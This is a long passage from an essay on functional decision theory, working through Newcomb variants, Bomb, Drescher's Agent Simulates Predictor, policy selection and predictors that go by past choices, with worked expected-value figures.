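Another reader of MacAskill's critique imagined raising the probability that the agent faces a lesion rather than a true Newcomb problem. At some point the best choice switches abruptly, although nothing else does. With Newcomb's payoffs, the switch comes only when she is about 99.9% sure that she faces a lesion. So an agent who thinks FDT's defenders are probably wrong about her predictor should still nearly always one-box. This assumes that she can treat doubt about what counts as dependence like doubt about which predictor she faces. Yudkowsky and Soares give no guidance on how to assign a probability to the first kind of doubt.

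### Smaller prizes

These thresholds are very low because of the payoffs. An FDT agent one-boxes when *d* is greater than *r*, and *r* is 0.001 only because Newcomb's prize is so large. Shrinking the prize while keeping $1,000 in the transparent box raises the thresholds considerably.

| Prize in the opaque box | *d* must exceed | Accuracy must exceed (equal error rates) | Credence in a 99% accurate modelling predictor must exceed |
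|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 55% | 10.2% |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 75% | 51% |
| $1,010 | 0.99 | 99.5% | No credence is enough |

With a $10,000 prize, an FDT agent is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing if the predictor is right 55% of the time. If the predictor runs simulations, she should one-box only if it simulates more than one person in ten. With a $2,000 prize, she should one-box only if she thinks the predictor is more likely than not to be modelling her. Lewis noticed that if *r*, the value of the thousand divided by the value of the prize, is high enough, the theories agree that everyone should take the thousand. He also noted that *r* may be somewhat above 0.001 even with the usual sums, if a person values each further dollar less than the one before.

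MacAskill remarks that someone can construct a Newcomb problem with any predictor who does better than chance. This is right if the prize can be arbitrarily large. A *d* of 0.0001, for example, requires a prize above $10,000,000. But the usual prize is so large that almost any amount of dependence is enough, which makes the standard problem a poor place to look for disagreements about weak or doubtful dependence. Those disagreements would show up much more clearly with a $2,000 prize.

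### Bomb

In some problems an FDT agent can tolerate hardly any error by the predictor. MacAskill offers one called Bomb as a counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left only if the forecast was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts, and left a note explaining that the forecast was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her again, so she has no reputation to protect.

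CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left.

The FDT agent believes the note but uses what she sees differently from the others. A CDT agent updates her beliefs on seeing the bomb and then compares her acts with the bomb in place. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of FDT, an observation determines which output the agent is choosing, in this case what her procedure returns on seeing a bomb in Left. When she imagines that output changing, she also imagines the forecast changing and the bomb being absent. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million. She reasons that if her procedure returned "two-box" on seeing a full box, she would probably be looking at an empty one.

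Let *e* be the predictor's error rate and *B* the dollar value of not burning to death. If the agent's procedure returns "Left" on seeing the bomb, the predictor will usually have foreseen this and left no bomb, so the expected cost is *e* × *B*. If it returns "Right", the agent pays $100 unless the predictor errs and leaves no bomb, so the expected cost is $100 × (1 − *e*). With *B* at $10 million, the two costs are equal when *e* is 1 in 100,001. Below that rate an FDT agent takes Left, and above it she pays the fee like anyone else. At MacAskill's error rate, the expected cost of Left is a tiny fraction of a cent, and the agent would prefer Right only if *B* were more than about $10²⁶.

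At the switching point *d* is 0.99998, so the forecast almost perfectly depends on her procedure. In Newcomb's problem she would keep one-boxing even if the predictor were wrong nearly half the time. Knowing *d* is enough there because the million is worth the same to a one-boxer as to a two-boxer. But the bomb harms only someone who takes Left, so the result depends almost entirely on how often the predictor forecasts Right for a person who would take Left. The predictor's mistakes about people who would take Right only save them $100.

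One commenter objected that the case exploits people's difficulty with tiny chances of terrible outcomes, which has nothing to do with FDT. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making errors more common. An FDT agent would then take Left if the error rate were below 1 in 11. At a 1% error rate, a procedure that returns "Left" costs an average of $10 and one that returns "Right" costs $99. This makes FDT's advice look much less mad, but an agent who can see the fine in the Left box still loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right.

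The case also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the forecast depends on what her procedure returns for an empty box, not on what it returns for a bomb. For the latter output *d* is zero, so FDT recommends paying the $100. FDT recommends Left only if the simulation saw a bomb too. In that case, as the commenter who raised the ambiguity pointed out, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cared only about herself, she might choose Right, reasoning that a simulation has nothing to lose but a real person would burn. The commenter thought that theories like FDT can't accommodate such selfishness, because they make an agent care equally about all her copies.

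Nobody could have evidence for an error rate as low as one in a trillion trillion, and another commenter thought it more probable that someone had misinformed her about the predictor. Suppose she suspected, before reading anything, that whoever arranged the boxes would put a bomb in Left whatever she was going to do. If burning is as bad as losing $10 million, an FDT agent would take Right if she gave that suspicion a probability above 1 in 100,000. Doubt about the predictor therefore works against FDT's distinctive advice to take Left in Bomb, although it hardly matters in Newcomb's problem. FDT would probably recommend Right to any realistic person in the situation.

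### Judging a choice by the odds beforehand

MacAskill can grant all this and still object that an FDT agent knowingly takes the worse option, since he may stipulate the error rate and the agent's trust in it. Under his proposed principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most, which in Bomb is taking Right.

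The decision theorist Abram Demski told MacAskill, in a comment on a draft, that FDT should do well by expected utility measured with the prior for the decision problem, meaning the probabilities before the agent learned how things turned out. MacAskill replied with an example about sandwiches. Suppose he first thought he preferred avocado to hummus, then tasted both and found he preferred hummus. He says it would be absurd to conclude that he should still choose avocado because his prior favored it.

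Demski answered that the agent should use the prior to judge policies, which specify a choice for each thing the agent might learn. Suppose the prior chance that he likes avocado better is 70%, and the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 and the other 4. Always choosing avocado is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 by the prior, while choosing whichever he turns out to like is worth 10. So under the best policy by the prior, he eats hummus once he has tasted both and found he prefers it, as MacAskill wants. Judging by the prior and updating on the evidence lead to the same choice here because nobody predicted what he would eat. They lead to different choices in Bomb because the predictor acted on a forecast of how the agent would respond to the evidence.

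This seems to me a complete answer to the sandwich, but Bomb is harder. Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who calls a bet irrational after losing it at a trillion trillion to one. Vaniver makes a similar comparison with people who board a plane that crashes. But the gambler has already lost and the passengers are already in the air, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the other box. A closer comparison would be a gambler who can still walk away without paying, and who got such good odds only because the bookmaker foresaw that she would pay.

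Vaniver also describes a bet much like that one. A predictor offers the agent a fair coin flip, two of the predictor's dollars against one of hers. Either side can back out after the coin lands, and the predictor will pay only if it forecast that she would pay when she lost. If she loses, she should keep her dollar according to Guaranteed Payoffs. But if the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying earns her an average of 50 cents a flip, while a policy of backing out earns nothing. With an imperfect predictor, paying is the better policy only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. Few people would find it monstrous to pay the dollar, which suggests that Bomb is persuasive partly because the agent burns. The two cases still have the same structure, and MacAskill can consistently say that she should keep her dollar.

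Demski goes further and says that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. On this view, we should judge an agent by how well she does across all the outcomes the set-up could produce. An agent who would take Left saves $100 and sees no bomb in nearly all of them. If the predictor were perfect, she could never face the problem. A causal theorist need not accept this rule, and can instead start from the fact that the agent is already facing a bomb.

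### "The million would be there"

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a linguistic difficulty about falling accuracy. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, and he thought that much of it relied on claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the box meant for the million is empty. In ordinary English, we would naturally say that if the agent took only that box, she would get an empty box. Schwarz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that she would find a million in it.

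Schwarz allows that when the predictor is highly reliable, we can hear "if I one-boxed, the million would be there" as true, by imagining an earlier forecast that fits the act. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading. But he thinks the ordinary reading, which holds the contents of the box fixed, becomes much more salient as the predictor becomes less reliable. If the predictor is right 55% of the time, hardly anyone would accept the sentence. Even someone who backtracked could say only that the million would be a little more likely to be there.

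If FDT's advice depended on sentences like that one, it would become steadily harder to defend as accuracy fell, long before *d* reached 0.001. But the FDT formula needs only the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent's procedure returns a given output. With the 55% predictor, the chance of a full box is 55% on one supposition and 45% on the other. Schwarz himself recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop the claims about acts and keep the supposition about outputs. In a case like Bomb they have to, because most of the benefit of returning "Left" on seeing a bomb comes from situations where the agent never sees one, not from what would happen if she took Left with the bomb in it.

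The point about English therefore affects how Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes explain FDT, but not the rule itself. Schwarz raises a more serious question for weak predictors. When an agent supposes that her procedure returned something different on this problem, should she hold fixed what it returns on other problems? This matters because a predictor with a rough model may simulate the right procedure on slightly the wrong problem. For example, the predictor might misremember the prize and simulate the agent choosing with $900,000 at stake. If the agent holds fixed her output for the $900,000 problem, the forecast does not depend on her actual choice, and *d* is zero. If she lets the two outputs vary together, *d* may be close to 1, but then, as Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have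 no rule for which other outputs should change with the supposed one, so nobody yet knows how to calculate *d* for a predictor of this kind.

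## A predictor whom the agent can out-compute

So far the agent has learned the forecast, if at all, from a note or by looking into the boxes. If the predictor is simple enough, she can also calculate the forecast herself. Suppose the predictor is a small computer program that has a full description of the agent's decision procedure but far too little computing power to run it. It has to predict her choice by reasoning about her, as someone might predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen without calculating any of the program's moves. The agent has a copy of the predictor's code and can run it from start to finish.

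The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed this problem in April 2010, and it became public in 2011 under the name Agent Simulates Predictor. He said he had derived it from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had discussed. He aimed it at Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the agent's prior. The problem also applies to FDT, which Demski describes as an umbrella term for theories of this kind in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

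### How the agent loses the million

The payoffs are the usual ones, and the agent and the predictor are both deterministic. The agent first runs the predictor's code and so learns what is in the opaque box. Whether the prediction is "one-box" or "two-box", taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more, so she takes both.

The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow the reasoning in the previous paragraph. It concludes that an agent who calculates the forecast and then picks the better act will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent runs the predictor's code, correctly gets "two-box", takes both boxes and receives $1,000. If she had been unable to run the predictor, she might have reasoned as an FDT agent does in the ordinary problem, one-boxed and received $1,000,000, so her extra computing power cost her $999,000.

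The problem is consistent, despite an early objection that the forecast varies with the agent's choice when we reason as the predictor but stays fixed when we reason as the agent. The predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent two-boxes, and each is right about what the other does. If the agent is mistaken, it is about what would have happened had she chosen differently.

She could also use her greater computing power to run the predictor's code and do the opposite of whatever it forecast. No predictor of this kind could be accurate about an agent who did that. But this would gain her nothing here, because a predictor that can't determine what she will do has no reason to fill the box.

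### Why the forecast looks fixed

The predictor based its forecast entirely on a description of the agent's procedure, and would have filled the box if given a description of someone who always takes one box. The agent can check this by running the predictor on other people's procedures and seeing the forecast change. But when she runs it on her own procedure, she learns the forecast and has no uncertainty about it left for her choice to resolve.

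This matters because formal versions of FDT have to derive what depends on the agent's procedure. One way is to calculate the probability that the box is full, conditional on each output. If the agent is already certain that the box is empty, that probability is zero for every output she considers. Another way is to look for proofs that a given choice leads to a given payoff. If she has proved that the box is empty, she can also prove that one-boxing would get her nothing.

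An agent who was simply given Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem would one-box even here, because the graph's arrow from her procedure to the forecast applies whatever she already knows, even when she can see the million. So FDT as they describe it gives the answer its defenders want. It fails when someone replaces the hand-drawn arrow with something the agent can compute.

Standard theories of rational choice make the difficulty worse because they assume that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that she can carry out every relevant calculation and knows whether every relevant mathematical statement is true. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) points out that this assumption leads to contradictions when the agent's environment contains descriptions of her. Such an agent would already know the forecast of any deterministic predictor whose workings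 she knew, even one that simulated her every neuron. Ordinary agents avoid this problem because they can't finish simulating themselves completely before deciding. The formal theories get Newcomb's problem right only while the agent doesn't know the forecast, and Drescher's agent has enough computing power to work it out.

### The problem in terms of proofs

A formal model makes the two kinds of advantage precise. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, a standard set theory that is much stronger. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that some act of hers leads to $1,001,000, then does the same for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, in that order. She performs the first act for which she finds a proof, and two-boxes if she finds none.

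In Drescher's case, the predictor searches only short proofs from the strong axioms, while the agent searches enormously long proofs from the weak ones. These are long enough to trace the predictor's program step by step, so she can establish what is in the box. If it is full, she finds a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it is empty, her search first succeeds with a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The predictor can establish that she two-boxes either way without searching her proofs one at a time, because its axioms prove that hers are sound.

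If we swap the two systems, the same agent does well. She now has the strong axioms but can search only short proofs, so she can't run the predictor. She can still prove that the box is full if and only if she one-boxes, because she knows that the predictor's axioms lead only to truths and that they are enough to verify her choice. She can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, though she can't prove that either choice leads to $1,001,000.

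| | Agent can run the predictor | Agent can only reason about the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's axioms | Weak | Strong |
| Agent's proofs | Very long | Short |
| What she proves | What is in the box | The box is full if and only if she one-boxes |
| Her choice | Two-box | One-box |
| Her payoff | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Perhaps the first agent is right to two-box, since her axioms can't prove that the predictor's are consistent and she therefore has no guarantee that it reasons correctly. But we could hardly give her that guarantee, because two consistent systems of this sort can't each prove the other consistent. She can also prove that one-boxing leads to nothing but not that it leads to $1,000,000, which is worrying because an agent who merely doubted the predictor could prove neither.

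Demski accepts that simplified formal versions of FDT fail on this problem. In his reply to MacAskill, he also shares the sense that FDT two-boxes more often than its defenders would like. So far, the best available method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements has given FDT only a version of EDT's conditional probabilities, which break down once the agent knows the forecast. Demski treats solving this problem as a requirement for a future account of dependence. That is a reasonable research plan, but FDT still has no general method for recognising dependence when the agent can calculate the forecast.

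### Choosing a policy first

The main fix is for the agent to decide how she will use the forecast before she calculates it. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, implements this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities.

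The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, which gives her rough beliefs about how well various policies would do. A policy is a program that takes her later, better-informed beliefs and returns an act. She chooses the policy with the highest expected value, then runs the inductor for the full time available and performs the act the policy returns. By the end she may know exactly what the predictor forecast, but that knowledge can affect her act only through the policy she already chose.

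In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor also has an inductor, but it runs for less time than the agent's. The repair works if the agent chooses her policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. At that point she doesn't know the forecast, and her beliefs still connect it to her policy, so a one-boxing policy looks much better than a two-boxing one. The predictor foresees that she will choose the one-boxing policy and fills the box.

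The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor's confidence determines the amount it puts in the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that she will one-box, she should one-box with a probability just above 95% and take both boxes the rest of the time, for an average of about $1,000,050. If it instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of probability she gives to two-boxing gains her $10 on average but loses her $10,000, so she should always one-box.

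Policy selection also handles some other predictions made by reading an agent's code. Demski imagines someone who builds an agent to plant flowers, examines its code and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before working out that it exists, it will choose to plant. If it starts out knowing that it exists, perhaps because it can already see the garden, policy selection doesn't work so easily. An agent that uses policy selection also refuses to pay in the termite letter case, as an FDT agent does.

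Demski nevertheless calls policy selection a "dirty trick", mainly because it has no rule for how early to choose. If the agent chooses too early, her beliefs are still chaotic and she may commit to something foolish. If she waits too long, she will know the forecast and two-box. There may be a good moment in between, but probably not for an agent who searches for proofs. She would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what she will do, but late enough to have shown that the predictor's reasoning is sound. The limits on what a system can prove about itself seem to rule out doing both.

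The repair also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses only as an experiment, which she occasionally does to learn what her options lead to. Suppose she could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. She would then cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would explode. So she can show that if crossing provably leads to an explosion, it does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove that crossing leads to an explosion. She therefore stays off a bridge that she could have crossed safely. Choosing her policy earlier only delays when she finds the proof. Demski is fairly sure of this result, though he had not checked the proof in detail.

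The agent is also stuck with the policy she chose. That policy may be able to imitate a better one, but if she keeps thinking about which policy to follow, she may no longer endorse her earlier choice.

The repair's implications for dependence seem more important than any of these limitations. Demski concludes that a decision problem looks different at different levels of processing power, and that no level's view is more correct than another's. The forecast depends on the agent's policy according to her early beliefs, with *d* close to 1, but *d* is zero according to her later beliefs. If he is right, an agent who asks whether a forecast depends on her decision must also specify at what stage of her thinking she is asking. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph has no way to represent that stage.

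### Learning to be predictable

An agent who meets many such predictors might learn to stay predictable without any theory of policies. Suppose each predictor tries to simulate her and succeeds only if she runs no program that requires too much computation for it to copy. She could notice that whenever she avoids such programs and takes one box, the box is full. In Oesterheld's theory, agents learn in roughly this way, repeatedly testing hypotheses and following those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

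However, the agent's learning may not converge. While she is one-boxing, the hypothesis that she could take the extra $1,000 without affecting the forecast looks attractive, but once she is two-boxing, the hypothesis that she controls the forecast looks attractive instead. And if she expects to face only one more predictor, she has no later rounds in which to benefit from being predictable.

Recent formal work on unequal computing power mostly studies problems other than Newcomb's. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) studies games between players of different power, and measures a player's power by the length of the pattern of moves that she repeats. It assumes that competition forces everyone to use all the power they have, so a powerful player can't choose a shorter pattern. Always taking one box is a pattern of length one, so if this assumption also held in repeated versions of Drescher's problem,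 a powerful agent couldn't always take one box, even though a weak predictor rewards it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does study Newcomb's problem, but it describes the predictor by its accuracy, which doesn't determine whether the agent can run the predictor.

### An agent who knows when she is simulated

Computing power can also help the agent. Suppose the predictor can simulate her, but she can tell whether she is inside the simulation. Pragmatic FDT lets her act on any mapping to the predictor that she can validate and exploit, so it recommends one-boxing in the simulation and two-boxing outside it. The predictor sees the simulated agent take one box and puts the million in the opaque box. The real agent then collects $1,001,000, the maximum payoff.

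The predictor has run the right procedure and still gets the forecast wrong. A decision procedure takes the agent's information as an input, and this one returns "one-box" for the input "I am simulated" and "two-box" for the input "I am real". The predictor calculated the first output and used it to forecast the second. Changing the agent's output for the simulated case would change the forecast, so *d* is 1 for that output, but changing her output for the real case would not, so *d* is 0 for that output. The same thing happens in Bomb if the simulated agent saw no bomb.

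CDT gives the same advice as FDT here if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. As Neal observes, a simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. The real participant's choice doesn't affect what is in the box. A CDT agent who knows which of the two she is will therefore one-box in the simulation and two-box outside it.

If the agent can't tell whether she is simulated, CDT may recommend one-boxing throughout. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* considers an agent who thinks it 50% likely that she is simulated. If she is, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the real agent's payoff. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore $499,500, and it is positive whenever she thinks the probability that she is simulated is greater than 1 in 1,001.

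*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) extends this idea to prediction in general, arguing that being predicted makes an agent uncertain whether she is the real one. In one example, a predictor is right 75% of the time, so the expected payoff beforehand is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. The predictor could achieve this accuracy by tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails and filling the box at random on heads. The paper asks whether every problem like Newcomb's has an equivalent version with simulations. Drescher's problem looks like a hard case for that proposal. His predictor never runs the agent, so an agent who knows how it works has no reason to suspect she is in a simulation, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

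The trick of one-boxing in simulation and two-boxing in reality works against a careless predictor. A better predictor would remove the clues that reveal the simulation, or read the agent's code and find the instruction to two-box when real. It would then leave the opaque box empty, and the agent would have done better with a procedure that one-boxes in both situations. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem also excludes the trick, because people like her can't always fool a predictor that is right about them 99% of the time.

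### Whether simulation is necessary or sufficient

The agent's real choice affects the forecast only if the forecast depends on what her decision procedure returns for the information she actually has when she chooses. A simulation that runs the procedure on different information may not meet this condition, even if it computes "the same function", because a function can return different outputs for different inputs.

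Whether simulation is necessary depends on which reading of subjunctive dependence we adopt. Drescher's predictor computes nothing like the agent's procedure. On the narrow reading, which requires the predictor to compute the same function as the agent, the forecast doesn't depend on her choice and she is right to take both boxes. The formal theories would then need no repair. Demski and others regard two-boxing here as a failure because a procedure that predictably one-boxed would have received the million. FDT's defenders give the same reason for one-boxing in the ordinary problem. Anyone who agrees that two-boxing fails here has to accept the broad reading, on which a short argument about the agent can create the dependence as well as a simulation can.

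The broad reading makes it harder to claim that FDT rewards agents only for what they do. An agent might decide to one-box after a calculation too long for the predictor to anticipate its result. In the version with proofs, the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't prove what she will do, so she gets nothing. Another agent who one-boxes for a simple reason gets $1,000,000. The two agents act the same way and differ only in how easily a weaker predictor can follow their reasoning.

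## A predictor who goes by past choices

A predictor who has watched the agent choose many times can predict her next choice without reading her code, simulating her or following her reasoning. If she has taken one box a hundred times, anyone can guess that she will do it again. It is less clear whether that guess depends on her decision procedure or merely correlates with it.

The AI researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2020 that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence leaves out predictors who go by past choices. The definition covers systems that compute the same function, but a predictor who only observes behaviour doesn't know what function the agent computes. The predictor can still infer something about the agent's source code from her past actions, perhaps in other problems like Newcomb's, and so guess better than chance. Casper thought this had the same effect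 as computing the same function.

He suggested instead that a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that the choice of her source code can't confound. The test is to imagine writing the agent's program before she enters the world, and ask whether a different program would have broken the correlation. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and a predictor looks only at eye colour. A programmer could give a brown-eyed agent code that two-boxes, and the predictor would still fill her box, so the prediction doesn't subjunctively depend on her. If the predictor goes by the agent's earlier games instead, code that makes her two-box now will usually have made her two-box then, so the correlation usually survives.

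The criterion reflects Casper's view that decision theory is about which source code to run. One of FDT's defenders objected that an FDT agent never picks her code, because the code is fixed and she only determines what it returns. The two views give the same advice for most predictors, but they can differ when a predictor goes by the agent's past choices. Choosing code means choosing what the agent does in every game at once, while choosing an output may mean choosing only what she does in this one.

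### One hundred earlier games

In *Critiquing Scasper's Definition of Subjunctive Dependence*, Heighn (2022) replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition already covers these predictors. In Heighn's example, a predictor has watched an agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times. It forecasts one-boxing if she one-boxed in more than half of those games, and two-boxing otherwise. The predictor has no model of her, but her decision procedure produced all 100 choices and will produce the next one.

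In the graph for this case, arrows run from the procedure's output to each of the 100 earlier choices and to the present act. The earlier choices cause the predictor's observations, which determine the forecast and so the contents of the opaque box. If the procedure returns "two-box", the agent two-boxed in every earlier game, the box is empty and she gets $1,000. If it returns "one-box", she gets $1,000,000. So *d* is 1, and an FDT agent takes one box.

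A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change the 100 past games. An EDT agent takes one box if she has forgotten how she chose before, since one-boxing now is good evidence that she one-boxed then. If she remembers, she already knows the forecast and takes both.

The example satisfies even the narrow reading of subjunctive dependence, because the agent's earlier selves computed her function and the predictor only copied down the results, as the scribe in Paris did. Heighn went further and argued that a procedure can affect the world only where something computes at least part of that procedure, so the definition covers every Newcomb-like problem that involves dependence. Drescher's predictor, which reasons briefly about the agent and computes nothing like her procedure, looks like a counterexample. Casper mostly conceded the original point, admitting that he had not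 cited Yudkowsky and Soares's actual definition and had probably criticised something closer to MacAskill's version of it.

A long record can make the forecast depend strongly on the agent's procedure even if she behaves erratically. Suppose she does the opposite of what her procedure returns 40% of the time. A predictor who has seen one earlier game and expects a repeat has a *d* of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With 100 earlier games, the predictor forecasts one-boxing about 97% of the time if her procedure returns "one-box" and about 2% of the time if it returns "two-box", so *d* is about 0.96. But the predictor still forecasts only 59% of her acts correctly, because her next act is just as erratic.

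One reader of Heighn's reply objected that the graph has things backwards. The reader argued that a brain does various things and we then pick a mathematical function that describes them, so the function doesn't determine what the brain does. The reader allowed that if someone sets out to write a program that squares numbers, the squaring function in some sense explains the program's output, but said that nobody built a person by choosing a function and implementing it. Heighn answered that a brain does implement a decision procedure, which determines what the body does.

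The objection is more serious for a track record than for two calculators. A hundred one-boxings fit the functions "always one-box" and "one-box for 100 games, then two-box" equally well. If functions only describe behaviour, an agent who takes both boxes in game 101 shows that the second description was right all along, without changing her earlier choices. Heighn's conclusion follows only if the agent's procedure treats every game alike.

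### One-boxing just over half the time

An agent who knows the predictor's rule can take advantage of it. Heighn learned how from a conversation with Soares. She one-boxes in slightly more than half of her games and two-boxes in the rest. The predictor keeps forecasting one-boxing, so the opaque box is always full. She gets $1,000,000 when she one-boxes and $1,001,000 when she two-boxes. If *p* is the share of games in which she one-boxes, her average is

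$1,001,000 − $1,000 × *p*

which approaches $1,000,500 as *p* falls towards one half.

To come close to that figure, she has to keep count. She might one-box in the first two games and then alternate, starting with two boxes, so that before every later game she has one-boxed more often than not. If she can't remember her record and leaves each choice to chance, aiming to one-box just over half the time is a bad strategy, because she will often have one-boxed in fewer than half of a sample of 100 games.

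| How the agent chooses | Chance that the opaque box is full | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes with probability 51% | 54% | about $541,000 |
| One-boxes with probability 60% | 97% | about $973,000 |
| One-boxes with probability 71% | over 99.99% | about $1,000,280 |
| Always one-boxes | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Keeps count and alternates | 100% | close to $1,000,500 |

If she chooses at random, she does best by one-boxing about 71% of the time, which earns her about $280 more per game than always one-boxing.

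She also has to know that the predictor uses a simple majority. If it instead filled the box with a probability equal to the share of past games in which she one-boxed, she should always one-box, for the same reason as when a predictor pays in proportion to its confidence. She must also expect to meet only predictors of this kind, as Heighn specifies, because a predictor that noticed she alternates would leave the box empty in every second game.

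### Building a reputation

Alternating does not require subjunctive dependence. A CDT agent who remembers her record and cares about her later winnings would do the same. Suppose she has one-boxed once more than she has two-boxed. Taking both boxes now would bring her an extra $1,000, but it would level the count and cost her $1,000,000 in the next game. So she takes one box, which puts her two ahead, and she can then safely take both in the next game. Her present choice affects later forecasts through ordinary causation, because a predictor will see it.

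She does this even if she knows which game is last. When two CDT agents play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, the usual argument is that both will defect in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. That argument fails here because the predictor follows a fixed rule and doesn't look ahead. The CDT agent takes both boxes in the final game, but she still needs a good record until then.

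*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that even causal theorists agree someone who can precommit to one-boxing should do it. A record of one-boxing serves much the same purpose, though it takes longer to acquire. So when someone one-boxes in a series of games, her choice is no evidence that she follows FDT.

The theories disagree if the agent can't treat her choice as an investment. Suppose she forgets each game before the next one begins, gets the same briefing every time, and doesn't know how many games she has played. A CDT agent realises that her present choice may be one of the 100 that the predictor will count. But it would change the forecast only if exactly 50 of the other 99 choices were to one-box. If she expects the others to be all alike, she concludes that her choice can't change the forecast and takes both boxes. She reasons the same way every time, and in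 the final game she finds the opaque box empty. An FDT agent treats all the choices as one output of one procedure. She takes one box each time, and in the final game the box is full.

A programmer once posted a short Python program that plays Newcomb's problem a little like this. It runs at least five trial games, continues until its forecasts are good enough, and then plays the real game without announcing the change. It also uses some randomness, so that even a player who remembers the earlier games can't tell whether the current one is real. This uncertainty can give even a CDT agent a reason to one-box. If the trials pay nothing, she should one-box whenever the chance that she is in a trial that will decide the forecast is more than a thousandth of the chance that she is in the real game.

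### An agent who can change her strategy

Casper replied to Heighn with an example. Suppose he has one-boxed in 100 games, the predictor expects him to do it again, and he is free to change his strategy. Casper argued that if he is trying to beat the predictor, he should not treat its forecast as depending on his next choice. He thought his own criterion made this clear, while Yudkowsky and Soares's definition left him unsure what to say. He might call the forecast dependent "so far", or wait until all the games were over and decide in retrospect, but neither seemed sensible to him.

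Heighn answered that if the agent's code changes, or if her strategy takes the history of play as an input, neither definition implies full dependence. This is right, and it limits Heighn's original claim. If an agent remembers her record, it is part of her input, and her procedure has never before received the input "100 one-boxings so far, last game". Changing her output for that input would not change her earlier choices, so *d* is 0, as it was for the agent who could tell that she was not in a simulation. An FDT agent here should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. The predictor can't punish her for planning this because it never looks at her code.

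Casper's criterion, strictly applied, also excludes the kind of predictor he introduced it to include. A programmer who can write any code can write an agent that one-boxes 100 times and then two-boxes, which breaks the correlation. The correlation holds only if we restrict the programmer to agents that behave consistently.

When the record of past choices comes from different problems, the verdict depends on which of the agent's outputs would change together. Suppose that in all 100 earlier games the opaque box held at most $1,010 and the predictor was a 99% accurate modeller. An FDT agent would have two-boxed every time, since a prize that small isn't worth the risk. Now a predictor who has seen only those choices offers her a chance at $1,000,000 and forecasts two-boxing. If her procedure returned "one-box" for the million, it would presumably still have returned "two-box" for $1,010,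 because the stakes are different enough to justify different choices. The forecast would be the same either way, so she should take both boxes, which gets her $1,000.

If the earlier prizes were $900,000, it is much harder to imagine her output changing for one prize and not for the other, since any argument for two-boxing at $1,000,000 would apply at $900,000 too. One possible rule is that two outputs vary together when the same reasoning determines both. Yudkowsky and Soares provide no such rule, which is the gap Schwarz identified, and this one would be hard to apply to a record of, say, whether she repays her debts. With the usual payoffs she may not need a rule, because one-boxing is better if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that her earlier choices would all have changed along with this one.

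FDT's advice is simpler if the agent has abandoned the procedure that made the record. Suppose she two-boxed 100 times as a follower of CDT, then read a defence of FDT last week and was converted. Her new procedure made none of those choices, so the forecast doesn't depend on what it returns. In a single final game she should take both boxes, and she will get $1,000. If her old procedure had one-boxed 100 times, she should still take both, and she would get $1,001,000.

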